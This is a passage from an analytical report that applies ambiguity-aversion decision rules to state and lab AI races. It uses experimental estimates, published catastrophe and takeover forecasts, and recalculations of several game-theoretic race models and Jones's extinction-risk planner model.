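| α = 0.65, near the top of the portfolio experiment | 0.640 | 0.060 |
| θ = 1.1, the median in the bag experiment | 0.678 | 0.022 |
| 7% premium, the median in the bag experiment | 0.665 | 0.035 |
| 14% premium, the average for two-urn bets | 0.672 | 0.028 |

The two premiums have to be converted before they can be applied to the race. In the bag experiment, the chance of winning was either 0.3 or 0.7, so delta was 0.2, as in the race. If both chances are equally likely, a 7% premium is 3.5% of the prize. In the two-urn experiments, the chance of winning on the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1, and a 14% premium is 7% of the prize. That corresponds to an α of 0.57 if utility is proportional to money and people consider every possible mix. Applying that α to the narrower range in the race gives a reduction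 of 0.028.

All of these reductions are far smaller than the 0.1 needed to make the state settle for 0.6. At an α of 0.55, ambiguity aversion changes the choice only in near-ties, when the settlement is worth between 0.68 and 0.70. Widening the range would rarely make the state settle for 0.6 either, because a state with α below two-thirds races however uncertain its odds are, and nearly everyone in the portfolio experiment was below 0.65. Few people are ambiguity-seeking enough to change the choice. If the settlement is worth 0.75, a state races only if its α is below 0.375, and few participants were below even 0.45.

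This conclusion could change because the α inferred from people's choices depends on the set of priors they are assumed to consider. The choices that fit an α of 0.55 also fit a maxmin chooser who takes only the middle tenth of the possible range seriously. If that person did the same in the race, considering only the range from 0.68 to 0.72, the race would again be worth 0.68. But if they took the whole range from 0.5 to 0.9 seriously, perhaps because it came from trusted advisers, the race would be worth only 0.5 and they would settle.

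The experiments may also understate ambiguity aversion. When an experiment pays for only one randomly selected choice, people can treat the random selection as a hedge. Dembo and colleagues cite evidence that this roughly halves the aversion measured in Ellsberg-style choices, but they argue that it matters much less in the portfolio experiment, where people didn't know which budgets were coming next. Even if hedging also halved the measured aversion there, the true α would be about 0.60 and the race would be worth 0.66.

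Some people are also much more ambiguity-averse than average. In the bag experiment, the premium had a mean of about 7% and a standard deviation of nearly 17 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above the mean would value the race about 0.12 lower, at 0.58, and would settle. Only a minority of people are this averse, but an individual leader may be one of them.

### Long odds and losses

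All these experiments concerned gains, and the chance of winning was usually moderate. Other studies have found that ambiguity aversion weakens, or becomes a preference for ambiguity, when a gain is unlikely or when people face a loss.

A lagging state hopes for an unlikely gain. Suppose it puts its chance of winning between 0 and 0.2, and a settlement would give it 0.11. Under expected utility with even weights, the race is worth 0.10, so the state settles. With an α of 0.4, the race is worth 0.12, so the state races. The front-runner, with much better odds, might be mildly averse to ambiguity. Applying a single α to both states would then overstate the laggard's willingness to settle.

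If the leading state's government believes it already has a lasting advantage, it may see both a settlement and a failed race as losses. Ambiguity aversion measured on gains could then predict its choice poorly. The government might also respond differently to a settlement described as a secure gain than to one described as a concession.

### What small bets can't show

The largest sums in these experiments were around the price of a meal or two, and it is unclear how higher stakes affect people's attitudes. Baillon and Placido's test pointed to weaker aversion as people's chances of winning were scaled up. Other research, cited in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), found more aversion with larger sums of money. Both results come from stakes far smaller than those of an AI race.

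Some evidence suggests that answers about urns relate to larger decisions. *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, a US study, measured ambiguity aversion with questions based on Ellsberg's urns and found, as noted earlier, that more ambiguity-averse households are less likely to own stocks. Savings matter far more to a family than a €20 bet. But households choose for themselves and can sell their shares later, whereas a government decides through officials and advisers and may be unable to undo its choice.

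A government might also consult a language model, and the model could be more averse to ambiguity than the officials using it. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a bet with known even odds and a bet with unknown odds but the same expected payoff. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, showed near-complete ambiguity aversion, far stronger than is typical of people, although it came close to maximising expected value when the odds were known. The result may not hold for larger models.

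A rival, unlike an urn, can act to lower a state's odds, so a government's caution need not mean that it has a high α. The experimenters also told participants which probabilities were possible, whereas a government has to work out its own range. The width of that range matters little to a state with an α of 0.55, for which the race is worth 0.69 if delta is 0.1 and 0.67 if delta is 0.3. For a state with an α of 0.9, the same change lowers the value of the race from 0.62 to 0.46, and the state settles instead of racing.

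## Forecasts and surveys: how wide is the range of probabilities?

A government considering a race has to work out its own range of probabilities, and it can start with published forecasts. Their estimates of the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe run from 0.12% to 75%. The government can't simply use these two figures as the ends of its range, because they are answers to different questions.

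### What the forecasters estimated

The 75% comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the example, imagined risk assessors estimate that going at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A rule capping each company's risk would reduce that chance to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month on average with three leading companies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates that depend on safety effort, with the same 75% when there is almost none.

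Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that recruits people with strong records of accuracy, asked 11 members for the probability of takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, with a pooled estimate of 25%. Five of the 11 had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, before they joined. These five had a pooled estimate of 14%, even though they thought transformative AI slightly more likely this century than the whole group did.

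AI researchers tend to give lower figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a survey published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2025, with medians of 5% to 10%. But researchers disagree a lot. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

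In a more recent study, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked them for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. On a nearly identical question in a 2022 tournament, the median answer was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts.

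The 0.12% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people from two camps. Everyone in the concerned camp was a domain expert, and most of the sceptical camp were superforecasters.

| Source | Who gave the estimate | Event | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Imagined assessors | Irreversible AI takeover | About 18 months at full speed | 75% |
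| AI Futures Project | Imagined assessors | Irreversible AI takeover | Same stages of development, with capped risk | about 40% |
| Greenblatt | One researcher | AI takeover | From the most to the least safety effort | 7% to 75% |
| Samotsvety | 11 forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% |
| Samotsvety | The same 11 | Any existential catastrophe from AI | If human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 38% |
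| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No fixed date or the next 100 years, depending on the wording | 5% to 10% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% (median) |
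| Forecasting Research Institute, earlier study | Two opposing camps | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |

An AI takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, and AI could kill that many people without taking over, for example if terrorists used it to make a weapon. Even identical probabilities can refer to different events. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers working on AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That matches Samotsvety's figure, but the survey question covered every cause, not only AI.

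Probability estimates can depend more on the threshold for harm than on which expert gives them. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. The word "catastrophic" doesn't reliably indicate the threshold. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports an 11% "catastrophic probability" for inequality and unemployment.

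Large gaps between forecasts can also arise because they assume different conditions. Suppose someone expects a 75% chance of takeover if development goes at full speed and 5% otherwise. If they give full speed a 29% chance, their overall estimate is about 25%, so they could agree with both the AI Futures Project and Samotsvety. This calculation and the others in this section are illustrative. Gan similarly argues that a probability for a full-speed race should be higher than one that allows for slower development.

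A single number that combines answers to several of these questions is hard to interpret. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk in their race model on a median of about 5% for extinction, the share of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and a 31% figure for "bad or extremely bad" outcomes. The 15% may be a reasonable guess, but none of those surveys measured the risk of a race between two states.

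### The chance of winning

None of these surveys included a question about who would win a race or whether victory would be decisive. The closest thing to evidence is an estimate of the current lead by the AI Futures Project, which puts the United States about four to eight months ahead of China. It adds that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms.

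Turning a lead into a probability of arriving first requires an assumption about how unpredictable progress is. Suppose chance events shift the gap between the two arrival dates by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of s months. A country that leads by L months then arrives first with probability Φ(L/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is about 0.91 for a lead of eight months with s = 6, and about 0.57 for a lead of four months with s = 24. This range happens to be close to the running example's range of 0.5 to 0.9, but most of its width comes from the choice of s, for which there is hardly any evidence.

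Building superhuman AI first may not be enough to win. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is so weak that China could obtain superhuman AI soon after they build it. Roussel and colleagues treat the winner's advantage as unknown and vary it, noting that other researchers have challenged the assumption that it would be decisive.

A state can also arrive first and lose control of what it has built. If a is its chance of arriving first when no catastrophe occurs and c is the chance of catastrophe, its chance of success is

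p = a × (1 − c)

If a is 0.74, the middle of the range above, p exceeds the settlement's 0.6 only if c is below about 19%. If c is 75%, p is at most 0.25, even for a state that is certain to beat its rival. A state that trusted the 75% figure could not justify racing, whatever its attitude to ambiguity. A settlement might also leave some risk of catastrophe. If it reduced c only to 40%, and a catastrophe would make the settlement worthless, its value would fall from 0.6 to 0.36, which is still more than 0.25.

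### Turning disagreement into priors

Even when experts answer the same question, a government has to decide what to do with their disagreement. Suppose seven advisers estimate the chance that a full-speed race would end in catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 95%. Assume for simplicity that the state is certain to win if there is no catastrophe. Its chances of success are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.05, which average 0.70, as in the running example. The settlement is still worth 0.6.

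| Use of the forecasts | Result | Delta | When the state settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range as the set of priors | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.45 | if α is above 0.39 |
| Range without the highest and lowest | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.125 | never |
| Equal weights (μ) on all seven | average 0.70, standard deviation 0.28 | 0.45 | if θ is above 1.9 |
| One pooled number as the reference prior | 0.80 | 0 | if λ is below 0.54 |

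Dropping two of the seven advisers cuts delta by almost three-quarters. When all seven are included, a single pessimist pulls the midpoint of the range down to 0.5, although the average is still 0.7. Even a state with α = 0.55, close to the average best fit in the portfolio experiment, then values the race at only 0.455 and settles. Once the two advisers are dropped, even a maxmin state races.

Samotsvety's range also depends on which figures define it. Half its width is about 44 percentage points using the 11 individual answers, but 5.5 points using the two pooled figures of 14% and 25%.

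Trimming makes sense when the aim is an accurate average and an extreme answer may reflect a mistake or a misread question. It is harder to defend before applying maxmin, because it removes the forecast that would determine the choice. A government could instead ask the outlying forecaster for reasons and exclude the forecast only if those reasons are unsound. This takes longer, and Samotsvety's members did not have time to write up their reasons.

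In the smooth model, the state can give the pessimist's 95% forecast less weight without excluding it. If the state halves that weight and spreads the rest evenly over the other forecasts, the θ at which it switches from racing to settling rises from about 1.9 to 3.7. At the median θ of 1.1 from the bag experiment, the state races with either set of weights.

But the state has to justify the weights. The member who compiled Samotsvety's forecasts gives the most weight to individuals with good judgement who have spent a great deal of time on AI risk, then to Samotsvety, then to other superforecasters. The compiler gives little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because forecasting isn't their job and many lack good judgement about it. The compiler admits bias about Samotsvety's quality, and a government that valued technical knowledge more could reasonably reverse the order. It should also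 be wary of treating forecasters as independent. Most of Samotsvety's members had read the same report on AI risk, and they discussed it together over several weeks, so 11 similar answers would have been weaker evidence than if they had come from 11 separate investigations.

Discussion can also narrow the range before a government sees it. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study from late 2025 that used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Convergence justifies a smaller delta if it comes from good arguments rather than from pressure not to be the outlier, which anonymity reduces.

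The last option in the table pools the forecasts into one number, which depends on the pooling method. The AI Futures Project proposes a weighted average of assessors' estimates, which gives a 30% chance of catastrophe in the example if the weights are equal. Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest forecasts, converts each remaining forecast c to odds, c / (1 − c), and takes the geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the five odds. This converts back to a probability of about 20%. At 20%, a state with multiplier preferences settles only if λ is below 0.54, compared with 1.15 at 30%.

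Without trimming, the geometric mean is 28%, but it is very sensitive to forecasts near zero. If the most optimistic adviser said 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would fall to 18%, while the simple average would barely change. Whichever method the state uses, the pooled number doesn't show whether the advisers agreed. Seven identical forecasts of 30% would have the same simple average as the seven in the example. The state can therefore allow for disagreement only through its choice of λ.

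### Do these probabilities mean anything?

All four methods assume that the advisers' numbers are informative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that they always are. He defines Knightian uncertainty as knowing the possible outcomes but being unable to assign them probabilities, and thinks catastrophic harm from AI may be such a case. He sees no basis for putting the chance of such harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 20%, 40% or 60%. Like Gilboa and Marinacci, he objects to arbitrary numbers, and he considers it arbitrary to give every possibility equal weight.

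Savage and Milton Friedman would reply that people reveal probabilities whenever they act. A state that prefers racing to a settlement worth 0.6 behaves as though its chance of success were above 0.6. Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities, but denies that those probabilities are therefore well founded. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but nobody would base policy on them.

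Sunstein's position is less sweeping than this suggests. He thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually defend some range, such as 1% to 5%. They can then use break-even analysis, which asks whether the same option is best throughout the range. For a state certain to win if no catastrophe occurs, racing beats the settlement under expected utility when

c < 0.4 / (1 − k)

where k is the utility of a catastrophe. If k is 0, the break-even risk is 40%. If k is −2, it is about 13%, and if k is −10, it is 3.6%. Suppose the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study applied their estimates of 0.12% and 20% to a race. With k at 0, both would race, so the government would not need to decide who was right. With k at −2 or −10, the concerned camp would settle and the sceptics would still race.

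When the range straddles the break-even point, Sunstein considers a rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He finds it most attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. The second condition is doubtful for AI, since he thinks eliminating every worst case would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A settlement that kept most of those gains would come closer to meeting that condition.

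Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem is more basic, because nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. They propose a process for moving events out of the last group. One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario and begin another round.

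US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. They contrast such scenarios with the vague questions on most prediction markets.

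In their model, the expected loss from a type of event is its yearly rate multiplied by its average damage. Suppose underwriters put the yearly chance of an AI-driven power failure at 2%, with average damage of $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If an analyst who doesn't use scenarios has a one-in-four chance of noticing this risk, the analyst's estimates will average $0.5 billion a year, which is $1.5 billion too low.

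This could help a government that is considering a race set the lower end of its range of probabilities, but not the upper end. If the underwriters are right, the risk is at least as large as the scenarios imply. It could be larger, because the estimate leaves out everything nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. The underwriters' numbers are also hard to check when the event has never happened. The model assumes that their errors average out to zero, but more rounds won't remove a bias that the underwriters share.

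Forecasters can answer part of the objection with their results on questions that get settled. Samotsvety publishes its track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also covered cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which the median expert expected to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Good results on such questions are a reason to trust a forecaster over someone who has never been tested. They are weaker evidence that the forecaster is right about a catastrophe by 2100, because no forecaster has a record on anything similar.

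Another reply is that rules for managing risk need numbers. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to estimate each company's risk so that the government can cap it. It concedes that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press for low ones. Even so, a published estimate of 1% gives critics something specific to challenge, which a refusal to estimate does not.

Experts' comparisons of risk between scenarios may also be more reliable than their estimates of its level. Experts in the 2026 survey put the risk by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. The choice between racing and settling depends more on the difference between their risks than on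 the level of either. The survey's medians imply a difference of 8 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's example implies 35, but for a different event and a different kind of slowdown.

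## Calibrated models: AI races and climate policy

How much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe depends partly on what the rival does. Several recent models of an AI race include the rival, so they can show when a state or company would slow down. But they compare expected payoffs, and none of them applies maxmin or any other ambiguity rule. This section recalculates some of their results with ranges to illustrate what such rules would change. These recalculations, and the small examples around them, are not results from the papers.

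*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, assumes "a definite probability" of disaster and teams that maximise expected utility. Each team chooses a level of safety, which slows it down, and the winner's level is also the probability that its AI does no harm. In this model, ignorance about capabilities makes disaster less likely. When two teams are bitter enemies, and capability and corner-cutting are equally important, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and 67% if both teams know both. The teams do know the distribution from which their capabilities are drawn, so they face risk rather than ambiguity, and the result is not evidence that ambiguity encourages caution.

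Later authors come closer to ambiguity but do not model it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mentions unmeasurable uncertainty when arguing for liability rules, but both states in the model are risk-neutral. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, treat the rate of disaster as "a known function" of technology. They cite Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on AI regulation that is robust to uncertainty, but that work leaves out competition between firms.

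### A moratorium when the risk is a range

A one-line version of the choice that Roussel and colleagues model, much simpler than their game, shows how much depends on their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Suppose a state gains 1 by racing safely, loses K in a catastrophe and gets 0 by pausing. If the chance of catastrophe is c, racing pays when

K < (1 − c) / c

If the probability of catastrophe is 15%, the state races as long as the loss from a catastrophe is less than 5.7 times the gain. If the probability instead ranges from 5% to 31%, the limit drops to 2.2 under maxmin and to 3.1 with α at 0.75. The 5% and 31% are two of the survey figures behind the 15%, but they describe different outcomes, so the range is only an example.

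In the actual game, a state that pauses can still win. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one pauses, the other's chance rises to about 82% at the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty. If we also assume that the winner takes everything, each state has two thresholds for K. It pauses above the lower one if its rival pauses, and above the higher one even if its rival races. The table shows both thresholds recalculated for different levels of risk, with the speed gained by cutting corners held fixed.

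| Rule | Risk the state acts on | One-line choice: race if K is below | Game: pause if the rival pauses and K is above | Game: pause even if the rival races if K is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk | 15% | 5.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Expected utility, midpoint of the range | 18% | 4.6 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.55 | 19.3% | 4.2 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | 24.5% | 3.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
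| Maxmin | 31% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

If a catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good, two expected-utility states face a problem of trust, because each will pause only if the other does. Two maxmin states will each pause whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. If a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, expected-utility states will race whatever the other does, but maxmin states face the problem of trust, so ambiguity aversion can make an agreement possible. At the α of 0.55 typical of the portfolio experiment, though, ambiguity aversion barely changes the thresholds for pausing.

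One cautious state is not enough to prevent a race. If K is 1 and a maxmin state faces an expected-utility rival, the rival races, and the maxmin state then races too because K is well below 2.9.

When the states are unequal, the weaker state's attitude to ambiguity can decide whether there is a race. Suppose K is 2 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Under expected utility, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to exploit the opening. If the laggard's α is above about 0.68, it pauses too.

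In the one-line choice, a smooth state that puts half its weight on each end of the range and has θ at 1.1 (the median from the bag experiment) has a limit of 3.6. The same θ hardly mattered in the running example, where less was at stake. A multiplier state with a reference risk of 18% and λ at 1.15 has a limit of 1.5, which is lower than the limit under maxmin.

Roussel and colleagues also find that greater technological uncertainty favors a pause. With the risk at 15%, doubling their measure of this uncertainty lowers the game's two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Some ambiguity rules have an effect this large, but the cause here is different. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, so racing against a pausing rival gives a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%. An expected-utility state responds to that change as readily as any other state.

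### When the catastrophe hits both sides

Slowing down helps in that game because the winner's safety determines the risk. Other models assume that a state can do little about the risk once its rival decides to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two identical countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks, gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. When

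(0.5 − x)(A − B) > shared cost

the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. When the shared cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

The report takes the shared cost as known. Suppose instead that it equals the probability of a catastrophe times a damage of 1.5, with A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.2. The left side is then 0.3. At the midpoint risk of 18%, the cost is 0.27, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 31%, the cost is 0.465, so they are in a coordination game. The game switches from one to the other at an α of about 0.58, just above the typical laboratory value.

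The effect disappears if the rival is going to accelerate anyway. Accelerating then gives 0.5 minus the shared loss from catastrophe, and holding back gives 0.2 minus the same loss, so ambiguity about catastrophe doesn't affect the choice.

Abraham and colleagues extend the model by letting the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, the ordinary returns from AI in the meantime count for more. In the example with the 18% risk and countries that stick to one pace, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint becomes stable when the baseline pace earns just over 0.003 more per round than accelerating alone would. A country whose AI companies are growing fast may doubt that the baseline pace earns more at all.

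Tan makes the disappearing cost the centre of a model. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. The leader pays an investment I and gains a prize V if the system is safe, while both states lose D if it is not. With a safety probability of π and nothing for the follower, the payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The difference between leading and following is πV − I, which does not contain D. Let V be 1, I be 0.1, D be 6 and the risk be 15%. Leading is then worth −0.15 and following −0.90, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that a large enough shared cost makes restraint stable. Tan attributes this contrast to timing, since the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before a race begins, while those in Tan's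 model are already in one.

Maxmin does not restore the deterrent. If the risk is between 5% and 31%, the worst case is 31% for both leader and follower. A maxmin state then values leading at −1.27 and following at −1.86, so it still deploys. The advantage of leading is 0.59, compared with 0.72 at the midpoint. For alpha-maxmin states with α above one half and for ambiguity-averse smooth states, the advantage lies between 0.59 and 0.72, so they deploy too. D can at most push a smooth state's advantage towards 0.59.

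Multiplier preferences are an exception. With a reference risk of 18% and λ at 1.15, the state stops racing once D exceeds about 3.8. At that point it acts as though deployment had a 93% chance of ending in ruin, so the prize no longer seems worth the investment of 0.1. Its decision to stop is closer to fatalism than to prudence, and it would keep racing if competing required no investment.

Ambiguity aversion can even speed up the race in Tan's model. Suppose a state is sure its own system carries a 15% risk but thinks its rival's risk is between 5% and 31%. Letting the rival go first is then the more ambiguous option. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy the "saviour premium", which equals D times the difference between the rival's risk and the state's own. With D at 6, the premium is 0.18 if the state uses the midpoint of the range (18%) and 0.96 under maxmin, which uses the worst case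 (31%). Tan quotes AI company leaders who justify their own speed in a similar way.

Tan proposes two remedies, which differ in how much they depend on the disputed probability. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To match what a planner acting for both states would want, the deposit must be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, whatever the risk. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, although smaller deposits would still help. The other remedy guarantees the follower a share of the prize. In the example above, the necessary share is 47% at a risk of 15% and 49% at 31%. Negotiators could therefore agree on a nearly equal split without first agreeing on the risk.

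*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms, which divide limited resources between speed and safety. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff below a critical market size, but above it firms race even though the expected payoff is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win. The prospects for restraint are better than in Tan's model, since a firm that convincingly commits to more safety can lead its competitors to slow down.

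People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that raised their own risk of a setback. Risk preference alone did not explain the unsafe choices. Participants also responded to their opponent's moves and to the fear of falling behind, which urn bets that people make alone would not measure.

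### A common rule that every lab would prefer

Gan calibrates a race between three AI labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The baseline uses the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a second calibration uses 25%. Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff.

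| Chance of catastrophe | Higher hazard | Lower hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 25% |
| Common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |

The common rule's worse risk figure is far below racing's better one, so a decision maker who cares only about this risk prefers the common rule under every ambiguity rule, whatever the parameter. The common rule's worst case still beats racing's best case when the delay is taken into account. At the higher hazard, the common rule stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. With Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, the labs' combined stake is worth about 79% of its full value under the common rule and 24% under racing. At the lower hazard, the figures are about 85% and 72%.

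The trade-off is different for a single lab. If all three labs are moving at the coordinated pace and one considers arriving a month earlier, its share of the added hazard is about 0.08% a month, but it gains 0.25% from less discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. The lab would hold back voluntarily only if the hazard looked about 33 times as large. If one lab slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%.

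Gan adjusts the strength of the contest so that labs devote half their computing power to research whether the hazard is 25% or 75%. The two calibrations therefore describe industries with different degrees of rivalry, rather than one lab with two priors. If labs in the less competitive industry came to act on the 75% hazard, they would accept a month's delay for a 1.7% cut in hazard, and at their current pace each month's delay would cut it by 8.3%. By Gan's figures, they would slow until research took between 0.33% and 3.1% of their computing power, with a chance of catastrophe between 12% and 33%. Pessimism about the hazard could therefore matter a great deal if the contest is weak. In the more competitive industry, labs must act on the full 75% hazard just to keep research down to half their computing power.

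Safety rules that don't limit speed reduce risk less than one might expect. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan calculates that if every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing would still carry a 53.6% risk, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more scope for restraint without a regulator. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other does. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but keeping pace with the threshold is not. At intermediate hazard levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only keeping pace is.

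Ambiguity about the hazard can change which joint path the firms prefer. Suppose they discount profits at 5% a year, racing together raises profits by 4% a year, and safety progresses at half the maximum speed. Pacing is then worth about 33 times current annual profits. Racing is worth 50 times current profits if the yearly rate of disaster is 1%, and about 29 times if it is 2.5%. With equal weights on the two rates, racing has an expected value of about 39 times current profits, so it is better than pacing under expected utility. Pacing is better under maxmin, and the firms switch from racing to pacing when α, the weight on the worse case, rises above about 0.78.

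Firms may still race even if they agree that pacing is better. If they can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* also examines trust, defined as the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. A firm that knows little about its rival may also have a range of values for this probability, and if it focuses on the lowest ones, it has little reason to stop first. Ambiguity about the technology and ambiguity about the rival can therefore have opposite effects on a firm's decision to stop.

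### How much extinction risk would a planner accept?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a simpler choice with no rival, in which a planner can use AI to raise economic growth to 10% a year at some risk of human extinction. Whether the planner should use AI depends heavily on risk aversion, meaning how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

In Jones's simpler model, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption to an average American, and this value rises with income. The planner should keep using AI until the value equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. Under logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a 2% risk, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so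 the planner stops at once.

A planner who doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 2% therefore faces a dilemma. Maximising expected utility with equal weights on both would mean using the AI for about 7.5 years, which roughly doubles consumption at an average extinction risk of 11%. Under maxmin, the planner would stop immediately, as they would under alpha-maxmin once α reaches two-thirds. But if risk aversion is 2 instead of 1 (logarithmic utility), even a planner maximising expected utility would use the AI for less than a year, so ambiguity aversion has little left to change.

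In Jones's richer model, the planner takes a single extinction risk when adopting AI. The next table compares the highest risks the planner would accept with the range of 5% to 31%. In the last two columns, AI also halves ordinary mortality.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Decision | Highest acceptable risk, with mortality halved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
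| 1.01 | 35% | adopt at any α | 57% | adopt at any α |
| 2 | 4.9% | reject at any α | 29% | reject if α is above 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.9% | reject at any α | 26.5% | reject if α is above 0.83 |

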